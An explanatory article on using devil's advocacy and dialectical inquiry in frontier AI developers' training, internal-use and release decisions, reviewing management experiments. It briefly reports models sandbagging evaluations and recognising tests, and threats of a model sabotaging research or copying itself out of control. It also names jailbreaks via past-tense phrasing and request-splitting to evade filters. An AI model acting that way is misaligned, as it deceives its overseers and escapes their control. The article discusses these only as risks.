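# Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry in frontier AI deployment decisions

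## What do AI developers decide, and what are the two procedures?

Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry are two procedures that build disagreement into a group decision. In devil's advocacy, one person or a subgroup is assigned to criticize the proposed plan. In dialectical inquiry, a second subgroup uses the same evidence but opposing assumptions to build a rival plan, and the group then debates the two. Management researchers have compared the procedures since 1969 as aids to strategic decisions, which are hard to check in advance and have serious consequences if they are wrong.

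Developers of frontier models (AI models among the most capable at the time) face decisions of that kind every few months. The best-known developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The public mostly hears about the decision to release a new model, but by then the developer has already made at least two others.

### Training, internal use and release

The earliest is the scaling decision, which is whether to begin, continue, enlarge or pause training a more capable model. OpenAI faced one in August 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a temporary halt, after which the company's largest planned training runs stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: a security incident the month before, and preliminary evidence that Astra, then in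 development, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and decides what to do about them. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies began to publish such documents voluntarily in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had one by March 2025. (METR is a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

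The next stage is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes this from development because the system is already doing useful work. It often operates under looser restrictions than any version customers will use. Employees may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and the company may let the model read its private code, change experimental code or launch training runs.

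This stage can last weeks or months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before the public launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing the model in April 2026, and it treated that internal use as a separate decision. In the model's system card, which reports its test results, Anthropic says that early signs in training worried it enough to hold a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, before letting staff use the model widely. The review was meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure.

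Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers to review their safeguards when they decide whether to deploy a frontier model or to "use it extensively internally", in wording that Delaney and colleagues quote. Neither law defines "extensively", as Kwon and Casper note, so a company has some room to choose when the duty begins for internal use.

Release is the third decision, and developers can restrict it to different degrees. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access among the options. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small number of partners, for defensive work only, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to a footnote in the system card, the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this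 restriction, so the decision had to be made on other grounds. Open-weight release is the least restricted option. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone can run or alter a copy.

### Why a decision about release can come too late

Testing just before release suits products whose main danger is to the buyer, such as cars and toys. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that this pattern suits frontier models poorly because they can do harm before release. Thieves can steal the weights, and employees can secretly misuse the model. The model may also pursue goals that nobody intended, during internal use or even training, and might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's control. METR still considers tests before release necessary, but it also wants developers to test earlier, at the latest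 before widespread internal use, and to forecast a model's abilities before training it.

The July 2026 incident that contributed to OpenAI's pause supports this point. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible for a break-in at another company, Hugging Face, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a review tied to public release would not have caught it.

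The decisions also differ in how easily a developer can reverse them. A company can switch off access to a model it offers through its own servers, and it can end internal use. METR observes that training is "much less reversible", since the weights exist from then on and someone may steal them. This comparison applies only if the company keeps the weights to itself. An open-weight release is at least as permanent as training, because no one can recall the copies.

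Choices about internal use also have a slower effect, helping to determine which models exist to be released later and how soon. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of release because developers use their best models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists controls on training and internal deployment, evidence before release, and safeguards for irreversible release as separate gaps in British law. A procedure for organised dissent that starts only shortly before launch would miss much of what worries the committee.

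### What makes these decisions hard

The tests are incomplete. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes a gap between how models perform in evaluations and how they behave in use. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, and some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. Testers also cannot think of every use in advance. Researchers have got past safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

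According to Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, the model scored so high on many of the company's most objective tests that the results were no longer very informative. Reviewers turned to noisy performance trends and to staff reports, which the company calls "inherently subjective". They also discovered oversights late that could have led them to underestimate the model. Anthropic still concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. That may well be right, but it is a judgement, and a competent reviewer with the same evidence could have reached a different one.

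Developers can make such judgements more rigorous by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a model that helps programmers, they might argue that it lacks the skills to cause a disaster, or that monitoring would stop it in time. Setting the argument out makes its weak steps easier to find. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cautions that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. A safety case is also designed to support one conclusion, so somebody else has to look for its flaws.

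A developer that delays a release for more testing also risks losing market share to a less cautious rival, as Bengio and colleagues note, and much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people who are not its customers. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and its argument concerned what happens when one developer pauses and others do not. The argument may be sound, but a company under commercial pressure would like it to be true, which is a good reason to have someone test it.

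A fair critic must account for the drawbacks of delay. OpenAI said publicly that its new safeguards came at "great cost", and experts interviewed by Fortune put the computing bill for investigating the July incident alone at between $4 million and $15 million. Delay also hurts people outside the company. A model that can attack software can also help defenders find and repair flaws first, and they lose that help if the developer holds the model back entirely. The Commons committee cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade.

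Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that a pause should last "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, rather than a fixed period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her remark and adds that market pressure will partly determine how long such efforts last. People at an AI developer can accept Toner's standard and still disagree about how much time is enough.

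Management researchers call a problem ill-structured when its goals, options or relevant facts are in dispute. All three decisions fit this definition, so more calculation will not settle them, and much depends on how the group making them argues.

### How able people agree too early

The best-known account of how groups argue badly comes from the Yale psychologist Irving Janis, who wondered how President Kennedy and his clever advisers could have approved the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *A brief history of groupthink*, Janis concluded that members of a close-knit group come to value unity so highly that they keep doubts to themselves, neglect alternatives and dismiss unwelcome information from outside. He called this "groupthink", and his proposed remedies included an impartial leader and competing teams working on the same problem.

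Janis's theory is famous but not well supported. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) called the evidence "at best, mixed", and Esser (1998) noted in *Groupthink* that hundreds of publications cite the theory but only tens report an empirical study of it. But the case for organised dissent assumes only that a group sometimes decides before it has heard the best objection, so it can hold even if Janis was not entirely right. Researchers have also tested the remedies directly.

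### Four ways to take one decision

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. Its safety team proposes to offer the model to all paying customers, with filters that block requests for help with attacks. Five executives must decide whether to approve the proposal.

Under the expert approach, decision-makers receive the safety team's recommendation and the reasons for it, then choose without any organised criticism. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* compares both procedures with "nonconflictual" methods like this one.

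Under the consensus approach, the executives discuss the proposal freely until all five can accept a decision. They might agree, for example, to launch after two more weeks of tests. Objections can come up, but no one is assigned to raise them, and an executive with a half-formed doubt may let it go because the other four seem content. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) used consensus groups as their comparison in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*.

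In devil's advocacy, one executive or a small subgroup must criticise the proposal. The critic might object that the safety team tested the filters only against amateurs, and that an attacker could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. The critic does not have to propose an alternative or believe the objection. A Macmillan textbook includes counterarguments "not sincerely held" in its definition.

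In dialectical inquiry, a second subgroup studies the same test results and writes a rival plan, called the counterplan. The safety team assumed that the filters would hold, but the second subgroup assumes that skilled attackers will get past them within weeks. It therefore proposes giving the model first to the firms that maintain widely used software, so that they can repair the flaws before anyone else can look for them. The executives then hear the two plans argued against each other.

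The management researcher Richard Cosier saw the requirement of an alternative plan as the fundamental difference between the two procedures, but he also raised the possibility that the alternative is unnecessary. If the benefit comes from exposing hidden assumptions, a good critic might provide it without anyone having to write a second plan. For AI developers, the alternative may be worth more than usual, because training and release both allow many intermediate choices. An attack on the launch plan could leave executives with only a yes or no. A counterplan gives them at least one other option, but it takes more work from people who have little time.

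A developer choosing among these approaches would first want to know how they affect decision quality, which most experiments measure by judges' ratings. The effect on the team also matters, because disagreement about the content of a decision (task conflict) can turn into personal friction (relationship conflict), and the executives who fought over this model will have to work together on the next. A procedure that improves one decision in a laboratory may also become less effective by the tenth launch, once everyone knows who will object and roughly what they will say. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a professor of management at Yale, told the alumni magazine that a person appointed as the standing guardian of good governance "gets typecast", and that colleagues then discount the criticism as part of the role.

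## How does each procedure work, step by step?

Richard Mason of the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced dialectical inquiry to management research. Mason (1969), in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, proposed two tests for any planning method. It should expose a plan's assumptions so that managers can reconsider them, and it should suggest new and more relevant ones.

Mason thought existing methods often failed these tests. The expert approach has trouble with the first because specialists settle on their assumptions before they write the recommendation, and an executive who reads it cannot easily tell the findings from the guesses. A devil's advocate has a good chance of catching a guess. In the example of the flaw-finding model, the guess was that filters tested only on amateurs would also stop skilled attackers. The second test is harder for devil's advocacy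 because the critic can stop after exposing a weakness. The executives still do not know what to assume about skilled attackers, or which plan would make sense under that assumption.

Mason tried his alternative at one company, RMK Abrasives. Two groups of senior executives held almost opposite views of how to run the business, and they proposed rival plans for a decision on which its survival might depend. No technical study could settle the matter in time. Mason interviewed both groups and set out their assumptions on a display board, with each assumption next to its opposite. Until then the executives had known that they disagreed, but not exactly where. He then took ordinary operating figures, such as profit and return on investment, and showed that each was consistent with either plan. After a heated debate, the executives wrote a new plan that incorporated both old ones, and they felt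 they had examined it better than usual.

The case is good evidence that the method can expose assumptions, but weak evidence that the new plan was better, because the method's inventor ran the session, the executives judged the result themselves, and there was no comparison company. RMK also had two opposing camps before Mason came. An AI developer's executives, by contrast, will often have only the safety team's proposal, so someone has to develop the opposing case from scratch.

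### Where the counterplan comes from

Mason took the idea from the Berkeley philosopher C. West Churchman, who wanted to know how an inquirer could be objective. In *Hegelian Inquiring System*, Churchman (1966) doubted that agreement among experts was enough, because if Jones counts as an expert on Smith's word, somebody then has to vouch for Smith. He proposed organised opposition instead, an idea he adapted from Hegel.

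On this account, data become information only when someone combines them with a picture of the whole situation. Suppose a company's records show what it costs to order stock, but the figure includes penalties that the supplier charges for emergency orders. Many of those penalties would disappear if the company controlled its own source of supply, so the recorded cost is right only for a manager who takes the present supplier as fixed.

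Churchman also sketched the idea formally. Interpreting a fixed body of data through a world view W, meaning a picture of the whole situation, gives a set of information, I(W). A function C[T, I(W)] measures how strongly that information supports a claim T. To make the best case for plan A, the inquirer looks for the W that maximises C[A, I(W)]. The opposing plan, B, is whichever other claim scores highest under its own most favourable W. A lone planner who worked like this would be rationalising, so as a safeguard somebody makes an equally determined case for B.

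B therefore has to be a fully worked-out rival. Churchman called such a rival the "deadliest enemy" of the first plan. In his example, the deadliest enemy of democracy was the Communist Party, which had a detailed programme, rather than "nondemocracy". For the flaw-finding model, "do not launch" is a fairly weak counterplan. Releasing it to software maintainers first is a stronger one, because it keeps much of the benefit of launching.

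The last stage is synthesis, which Churchman distinguished from bargaining. A synthesis should be a wider view in which the original disagreement becomes a minor point, as when two boys squabble over a toy and their mother takes them to the playground, where the toy no longer matters. Churchman admitted that how anyone finds such a view was the hardest part of the scheme to understand. The practical versions of dialectical inquiry replace this step with a set of instructions.

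### The steps of devil's advocacy

Roberto (2001), in *Decision-Making Exercises (A), (B), and (C)*, describes a classroom exercise at Harvard Business School that follows the procedures Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan tested in 1986. Students first discuss a business case until they reach consensus. Half the class then tries devil's advocacy on another case while the other half tries dialectical inquiry. The Open University's *Difference and challenge in teams*, a course for managers, adds details for use inside an organisation. Put together, the steps of devil's advocacy are these:

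1. The group splits into proposers and critics. One person can fill the critic's role.
2. The proposers write down their recommendation, the assumptions behind it and the main facts that support it.
3. The critics go through every part of that document, looking for inconsistencies, inaccuracies and irrelevant material. They write a critique that gives the reasons against the plan.
4. The critics deliver the critique, either as a report or in a live session that the decision-makers watch.
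5. The proposers revise the plan to meet the objections that they accept as valid, and the critics examine the revision.
6. The decision-makers accept the plan, modify it or send it back for redevelopment.

In Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan's version, the two subgroups make the decision themselves. They repeat the critique and revision until both can accept the result, then write down the final recommendation with its assumptions.

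A hurried organisation will probably skip the fifth step. If executives ask for a critique the day before a launch, they will hear the objections but have no repaired plan to consider. The second step is also easy to neglect. Without a written list of assumptions, critics tend to attack whatever the proposers chose to mention.

### The steps of dialectical inquiry

Dialectical inquiry needs more people and more documents. The Open University's version has three groups, although a small organisation can reduce each of them to one person:

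1. The organisation forms a proposal group, a counterproposal group and a review group. The senior manager responsible for the decision sits in the review group.
2. The proposal group develops a plan, writes a short list of its key assumptions and hands the list to the counterproposal group.
3. The counterproposal group takes the assumptions one at a time and looks for a plausible opposite to each. It uses these opposites to reinterpret the old data and to look for new data, and then it writes the counterplan.
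4. Both groups present their plans to the review group. They name the data and assumptions that they consider important, and they probe the weaknesses of the other plan. The review group listens for important assumptions that neither side has mentioned.
5. A facilitator keeps the debate civil and ends it when the arguments begin to repeat themselves. Everyone then takes a break to talk about something else.
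6. The groups pool the assumptions that figured in the debate and discard the unsatisfactory ones. Where two assumptions still compete, the groups reword them so that both sides can accept them, or devise a simple test to decide between them.
7. From the agreed list, the groups write a new plan together.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan used only two subgroups, which debated their assumptions and recommendations directly. In both versions, the group tries to settle the assumptions before it chooses what to do. The main difference in how the two procedures end is that devil's advocacy leaves the original plan repaired or rejected, while dialectical inquiry is supposed to produce a plan that neither side proposed at the start.

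Mason's procedure resembles a trial, except that both sides argue from the same figures instead of each choosing the evidence that helps it. Only their assumptions can then explain why they disagree. The Open University's third step relaxes this rule by letting the second group look for new data. This makes sense when the proposers have overlooked something, but makes it harder to tell whether the plans differ because of their assumptions or their evidence.

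### A version for larger groups

Mason later developed a longer procedure, strategic assumption surfacing and testing, with Ian Mitroff and James Emshoff, as part of a line of work on ill-structured problems. *On Strategic Assumption-Making* (Mitroff and Emshoff, 1979) argued that these problems need a method centred on conflict and challenging assumptions, very different from the method for well-structured problems. *Assumptional Analysis*, from the same year, divided the work into uncovering the key assumptions, analysing their effects and challenging them.

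The Institute for Manufacturing's *Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing* sets out five phases. In the first, the organiser forms several groups of six to eight people. The members of each group should get on well, but the groups should differ in knowledge and point of view, and each should start from a different policy option. Two groups need at least twelve people, so the five executives in the running example would have to bring in staff.

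In the second phase each group meets alone and lists its assumptions. One way to begin is to name everyone with a stake in the decision and ask what the plan takes for granted about each of them. In the third phase the group removes the irrelevant assumptions. It asks of each one whether the opposite, if true, would matter much to the issue, and it drops the assumption if the answer is no. It then rates the rest for importance and certainty. For the plan to launch the flaw-finding model to all customers, an invented set of ratings might look like this:

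| Stakeholder | Assumption | Important? | Certain? | What the group does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software maintainers | They want to hear about flaws before attackers do | Yes | Yes | Builds the plan on it |
| Skilled attackers | They cannot get past the filters within weeks | Yes | No | Investigates it |
| Paying customers | They would like access this month | No | Yes | May drop it |
| Trade press | Its reviews will be favourable | No | No | May drop it |

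The groups come together in the fourth phase. A spokesperson for each group presents its ratings and most important assumptions, and at first the others may ask only clarifying questions. The participants then combine all the assumptions and debate them. They adopt the assumptions they agree on as premises, and modify the contentious ones or debate them further.

The fifth phase is the synthesis. Participants propose assumptions that might resolve the remaining disputes, and whatever they cannot resolve becomes a subject for investigation. They record the results in a planning book, which ranks the critical issues, describes what is known about each, and lists current and planned work to learn more. When the decision is due, the participants hold a final debate using the new information and choose a policy.

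Researchers using this method investigate the assumptions rated important and uncertain, so they can miss important assumptions that everyone is wrongly sure of, which may be the worst mistakes. The plan will then rest on those assumptions unless another group rates them differently, so it is important that the groups see the problem differently.

### Why one test result can support two plans

Mason showed the executives at RMK that the same figures fitted two opposed plans. Probability theory explains how this can happen without anyone reasoning badly. Mitroff's *A Communication Model of Dialectical Inquiring Systems* (1971) combined Bayesian probability with Russell Ackoff's theory of communication. Bayesian probability gives rules for revising a belief when new evidence comes in, and Ackoff's theory describes a message by its effect on the person who receives it. Mitroff rejected the usual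 sharp distinction between "fact" and "theory", and concluded that people can understand an issue only by witnessing the strongest possible debate about it.

An invented example that needs only Bayes' rule shows the main point. Two reviewers both start with a probability of 0.30 that a new model is dangerous. A test then finds no dangerous ability. The reviewers agree that a harmless model would produce this result with probability 0.95, but they disagree about how often a dangerous model would. The first reviewer thinks the testing was thorough and puts that probability at 0.10. The second thinks the testing was weak and puts it at 0.70.

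Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model is dangerous after the clean result:

P(dangerous | clean) = P(dangerous and clean) ÷ [P(dangerous and clean) + P(harmless and clean)]

| | Thorough testing | Weak testing |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and clean | 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.030 | 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.210 |
| Harmless and clean | 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665 | 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665 |
| Any clean result | 0.695 | 0.875 |
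| Dangerous, given a clean result | 0.030 ÷ 0.695 ≈ 4% | 0.210 ÷ 0.875 = 24% |

The first reviewer can reasonably recommend a launch and the second a restricted release. They agree about what the test found and disagree only about the quality of the testing. If they argue about the result instead, they may solve the wrong problem, which is the error that concerned Mitroff and Betz (1972) in *Dialectical Decision Theory*.

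Once the reviewers have found the assumption that divides them, they can investigate it. For example, they could give the testers another model known to have the dangerous ability and see whether they find it. They can also work out how much the answer matters. Suppose the executives think the testing was equally likely to be thorough or weak, whether or not the model is dangerous. A dangerous model would have a 40% chance of passing, and a clean result would leave a 15% chance that the model is dangerous. If the company will launch to everyone only when that chance is below 10%, the executives need to be about 76% confident that the testing was thorough. They can then debate whether they are that confident, which is much more useful than debating whether the model "passed".

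The example also shows where the dialectical argument stops working. If the test had found a dangerous ability, the same assumptions would lead the first reviewer to put the probability of danger at 89% and the second at 72%, and almost any company would make the same launch decision at either figure. Some evidence is bad news under every reasonable assumption, so early writers on dialectical inquiry went too far in supposing that people could use a single body of data to support both a plan and a counterplan on any important issue. A clean result from an incomplete set of tests is more ambiguous, and AI developers often have to base decisions on such results.

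### What each procedure can miss

The Open University warns that devil's advocacy tends to emphasise the negative. If the critics discredit the only plan, executives might abandon a useful product or, under commercial pressure, approve it anyway. The procedure does not compare the plan with an alternative, so critics can defeat a proposal that is better than anything else available. Any plan to release a very capable model will have serious flaws, and executives need to know whether another plan would have worse ones. Cosier and Mitroff later disagreed in print about whether this need justifies the work of writing a counterplan.

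A counterplan, however, gives the executives only one more option. Churchman asked of his own scheme, "Why the sacred number two?", since there could easily be three or more competing proposals. In the running example, a debate between launching to everyone and launching to software maintainers may leave out a weaker version of the model, or a launch to any customer who passes an identity check. The proposers also strongly influence the opposing plan, because the second group reverses the assumptions on their list and may never question one that they left off. If both groups assume that nobody will steal the model's weights, they could debate without ever mentioning theft. The review group is supposed to notice such gaps, but its members may well share the assumption.

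Churchman complained that Hegel's way of learning "belongs to a leisure class, where time and cost are of no concern". He thought an inquirer who weighs the risk of bias against the time and expense of removing it may be more objective than one who examines everything.

Dialectical inquiry can also produce a compromise that everyone accepts but no evidence supports. The Open University suggests combining and rewording rival assumptions to include each side's point. This can work well when the two sides want different things, but it can lead to an unsupported compromise when they disagree about a fact. The two reviewers might agree that the testing was "fairly thorough", settle on a 14% chance of danger because it is halfway between 4% and 24%, and recommend a launch to half the customers, all without learning anything about the testing. The Open University also suggests using a simple test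 to decide between the assumptions, which is much better for a dispute like theirs if there is time to run it before the launch date.

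## Do groups that use either procedure make better decisions?

Groups that use either procedure usually make better decisions, if "better" means that judges rate their plans more highly. In the best-known face-to-face experiments, these groups produced higher-rated plans than groups that talked freely until everyone agreed. Results for groups working by computer are more mixed, and few of the experiments used a problem with a known right answer.

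*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) counted 52 studies of these techniques since Mason's. In some of them, people made predictions alone. Executives at an AI developer decide together, so experiments with group discussion are a better guide to what would happen there.

### Comparisons with free discussion

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision-Making*, had groups analyse a business case using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or the consensus approach. Judges gave higher ratings to the recommendations, and the assumptions behind them, from groups that used either procedure than to those from consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. The consensus groups were the most satisfied.

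Dialectical inquiry's good results on assumptions are unsurprising, since half the group has to write an opposite for each assumption on the proposers' list. The test also slightly favors dialectical inquiry, because people who have spent the session working on assumptions ought to do well when judges grade assumptions. The ratings of the recommendations are more informative, because every group was trying to write a good recommendation.

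Three years later, *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) repeated the comparison with middle managers involved in strategic planning. The abstract describes them as "fast-advancing", so they were closer to an AI developer's executives than most experimental subjects are. Both procedures again led to significantly better decisions than consensus, and this time they did not differ from each other. Compared with members of consensus groups, managers who used either procedure reported rethinking their own assumptions and recommendations more, but they accepted their group's decision less readily.

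The managers in this longitudinal study used their approach more than once. With experience they made better decisions, re-evaluated their views more critically, reacted more favourably and finished sooner. A company that thinks organised dissent takes too long should therefore not judge it by the first attempt, and might practise on a minor product decision before using it on a frontier model. But experience helped with all three approaches, including consensus, so the improvement is not in itself a reason to prefer dissent.

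### Where the improvement comes from

A group can do better than its average member in two ways. It can identify its most able member and adopt that person's plan, or it can combine what several people know into a plan that none of them would have written alone. Schweiger and Sandberg used new data to test which was happening, comparing each group's work with the average of its individual members and with the best of them.

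Suppose judges give four people's own plans 4, 5, 5 and 6 points out of ten. A group plan that earns 5 points is no better than the average member's. A group could earn 6 by copying its best member, but to earn 7 it has to produce something new. In the table of their results, "higher" means significantly higher:

| Approach | Recommendations against the average member | Assumptions against the average member | Recommendations against the best member | Assumptions against the best member |
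|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialectical inquiry | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Devil's advocacy | Higher | Higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Consensus | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Outperforming its best member is a demanding test for a group, partly because luck affects who is rated best. If four people are equally able and the judges' ratings vary at random with a standard deviation of one point, the highest of the four ratings will on average be about one point above their true level. A group has to beat that inflated rating, so it is impressive that groups using either procedure did so with their recommendations.

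The consensus result is harder to interpret, because an experiment can easily miss a modest gain. Still, it fits the worry that an executive with a half-formed doubt won't pursue it when everyone else seems content. In the flaw-finding model example, one executive may understand how attackers get past filters while another knows how long software maintainers take to repair a flaw. The plan to give maintainers the model first depends on both facts, and a group that quickly accepts the safety team's proposal may never consider them together.

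Some of the improvement may come from reviewing the plan a second time and have little to do with disagreement. Groups using either procedure go over the plan at least twice, once to write it and again to attack or debate it, whereas a consensus group can stop as soon as its members agree. Researchers could separate the two effects by having consensus groups spend just as long reviewing their own plans. The result would be useful to busy companies, because a second review is much easier to organise than a debate.

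### What a judge's rating leaves out

Judges can spot a plan that contradicts itself or ignores an obvious danger, but they can't tell whether it would have worked, because nobody carries out the plans written for a business case. They may also give high marks to a thorough document whose main assumption is wrong. A higher rating is therefore weaker evidence of a better decision than a better outcome would be. Still, some measure of this kind is hard to avoid for ill-structured problems, and a board reviewing a launch proposal is in much the same position as the judges.

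Chanin and Simko (1991) tried to avoid using judges. *The Boundaries Extended* repeated the 1986 design with the Executive Game, a computer simulation in which teams run a company. Sixteen groups of four students took part over a semester, and eight groups of four managers took part over a single day. The researchers divided the groups among dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy, consensus and a control condition. Groups using dialectical inquiry budgeted significantly more for new plant and research and development than groups in any other condition, which the researchers took as a sign of better long-term planning.

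That measure is objective, but it may not measure quality, because heavy investment is good for a company only if it pays off. Chanin and Simko criticized research on these methods for seldom measuring the results of the plans, even though simulations make such measures easy to obtain. Yet their own paper reports only investment figures as a measure of the decisions. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it judged its launch decisions by the number of weeks spent on testing. The experiment also had only four student groups and two manager groups for each approach.

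The study casts doubt on one finding from 1986, since its participants were more satisfied with dialectical inquiry than with consensus. Chanin and Simko report that both students and managers found the debate "exhilarating". People may enjoy an argument more in a game with several rounds than in a single written case.

They also doubted that a real company would find staff willing to contradict a colleague's plan completely. They suggested a variant called dialectical exchange, in which two subgroups develop plans, swap them, and each argue for the plan the other wrote. They hoped this would reduce parochial argument but did not test it.

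### Results that depend on the group and the comparison

Valacich and Schwenk compared the two procedures with the expert approach rather than with consensus. Groups using devil's advocacy developed and considered more alternative solutions to a case problem than groups using dialectical inquiry or the expert approach, and chose higher-quality recommendations.

The number of alternatives is surprising because a devil's advocate does not have to propose any. In this experiment, criticism seems to have led people to look for other options. Dialectical inquiry may have had the opposite effect if groups treated the decision as a choice between the two plans presented to them, but that explanation is a guess.

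The kind of people in the group may also matter. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994) had 25 groups do a complex planning task using one procedure or the other. They grouped people with similar scores for cognitive complexity, roughly the ability to see an issue from several angles and relate those angles to one another. Groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer to write their plans.

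Participants with low cognitive complexity who used devil's advocacy made worse recommendations than the other groups and participated less equally. Perhaps they could find fault with a plan but had trouble using the criticism to build a better one. If so, a ready-made counterplan would have helped them. AI executives probably score high on tests of cognitive complexity, but even a very able security specialist may see a launch from only one angle.

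The experiment spread 25 groups over four combinations of procedure and complexity, with only about six in each, so one unusually good group could noticeably affect the result. It also compared the two procedures only with each other, so it cannot show whether either is better than free discussion.

### When the group meets by computer

The evidence for organised dissent is weaker for meetings held partly in chat or shared documents, as many are at AI companies. *Conflict Management in Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus-Based Decision Making Approaches* (Tung and Quaddus, 2001) summarises three earlier experiments with group support systems, software that lets members type comments and vote. Tung (1992) found that both procedures led to more valid assumptions than consensus. Tung and Heminger (1993) found this advantage only for dialectical inquiry, and no other difference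 between the approaches. Lee and colleagues (1995) found no difference in assumptions, but both procedures produced better recommendations.

All three experiments favoured organised dissent on some measure, but not the same one. This is weaker evidence than the same result found three times, because a researcher who checks several measures is more likely to find a difference by luck.

Fjermestad (2005), in *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches*, found that dialectical inquiry had no advantage over a constructive form of consensus in decision effectiveness. The groups met remotely through a computer system. Members of the dialectical groups thought they had evaluated the problem more deeply, but members of the consensus groups were more willing to accept the decision and to work together again. An organisation that asks its executives whether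 the debate was thorough could therefore get an encouraging answer without having made a better decision.

Tung and Quaddus's own experiment suggests that dialectical inquiry might add little in this setting partly because it may not produce much more disagreement about the task than consensus does. They gave 172 students in 37 groups a budgeting task and a strategic planning task, then asked about their disagreements. They did not measure decision quality. On their scale for disagreement about the task, devil's advocacy groups averaged about 37 in both tasks, dialectical groups about 33, and consensus groups 33 in one task and 31 in the other. The difference between dialectical inquiry and consensus was not significant.

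Tung and Quaddus attribute this result to the software, which kept comments anonymous, so members of consensus groups felt free to criticise one another without a procedure that required it. If so, anonymity can produce some of the criticism that organised dissent is meant to produce, with less effort. However, they analysed the 172 students as separate cases, although people in the same discussion tend to give similar answers. Their evidence is therefore closer to that of 37 cases than 172, and only eight of the groups used dialectical inquiry.

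Valacich and Schwenk also compared groups that met face to face with groups that communicated by computer. The computer groups considered more alternatives and were more satisfied with the process, but they needed more rounds of voting to agree. A developer might therefore collect objections in writing and then meet in person to decide, although the experiment did not test that combination.

The type of task may explain some of the disagreement between experiments. Tung and Quaddus cite Murrell and colleagues (1993), who found that high-conflict procedures helped with disjunctive tasks, in which one member's good answer is enough for the whole group. The procedures hurt performance on additive tasks, in which the members' outputs are combined, and made no difference on conjunctive tasks, in which the weakest member limits the result. Looking for a fatal flaw in a launch plan is close to a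 disjunctive task, provided the others listen to the person who finds it. Working through hundreds of test transcripts is an additive task, so a devil's advocate would mostly hinder it.

### When the right answer exists but nobody has all of it

Psychologists can test group decisions without relying on judges by using a task called a hidden profile. The facts known to everyone point to a poor option, and the group can identify the best one only if members share what each of them alone knows. Groups are bad at this because they spend most of their time discussing facts that everyone already has.

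A release decision can have the same structure. Suppose all five executives know that the filters on the flaw-finding model passed their main tests. One has also heard that a contractor got past the filters by splitting up a request. Another knows that the monitoring team is short of staff, and a third knows that maintainers need two months to repair the flaws already found. Each of these facts may seem too minor to delay a launch, but together they make a good case for restricting it. A critic who asks for reasons not to launch gives all three executives a reason to mention what they know.

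Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested devil's advocacy on a problem of this kind. Groups that used it made better decisions than groups in free discussion. This evidence is valuable because a better decision meant choosing the superior solution, regardless of how a judge might rate the argument for it. These groups also had more personal friction, which the researchers thought might make the solution harder to carry out. They recommended the technique only for teams already used to constructive criticism.

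They also warned that the benefit may shrink when the profile is more strongly hidden, as similar experiments had suggested. That would be a serious limitation, because a company most needs help when nearly all the familiar evidence points the wrong way, and a critic who knows only that evidence will have little to say against it.

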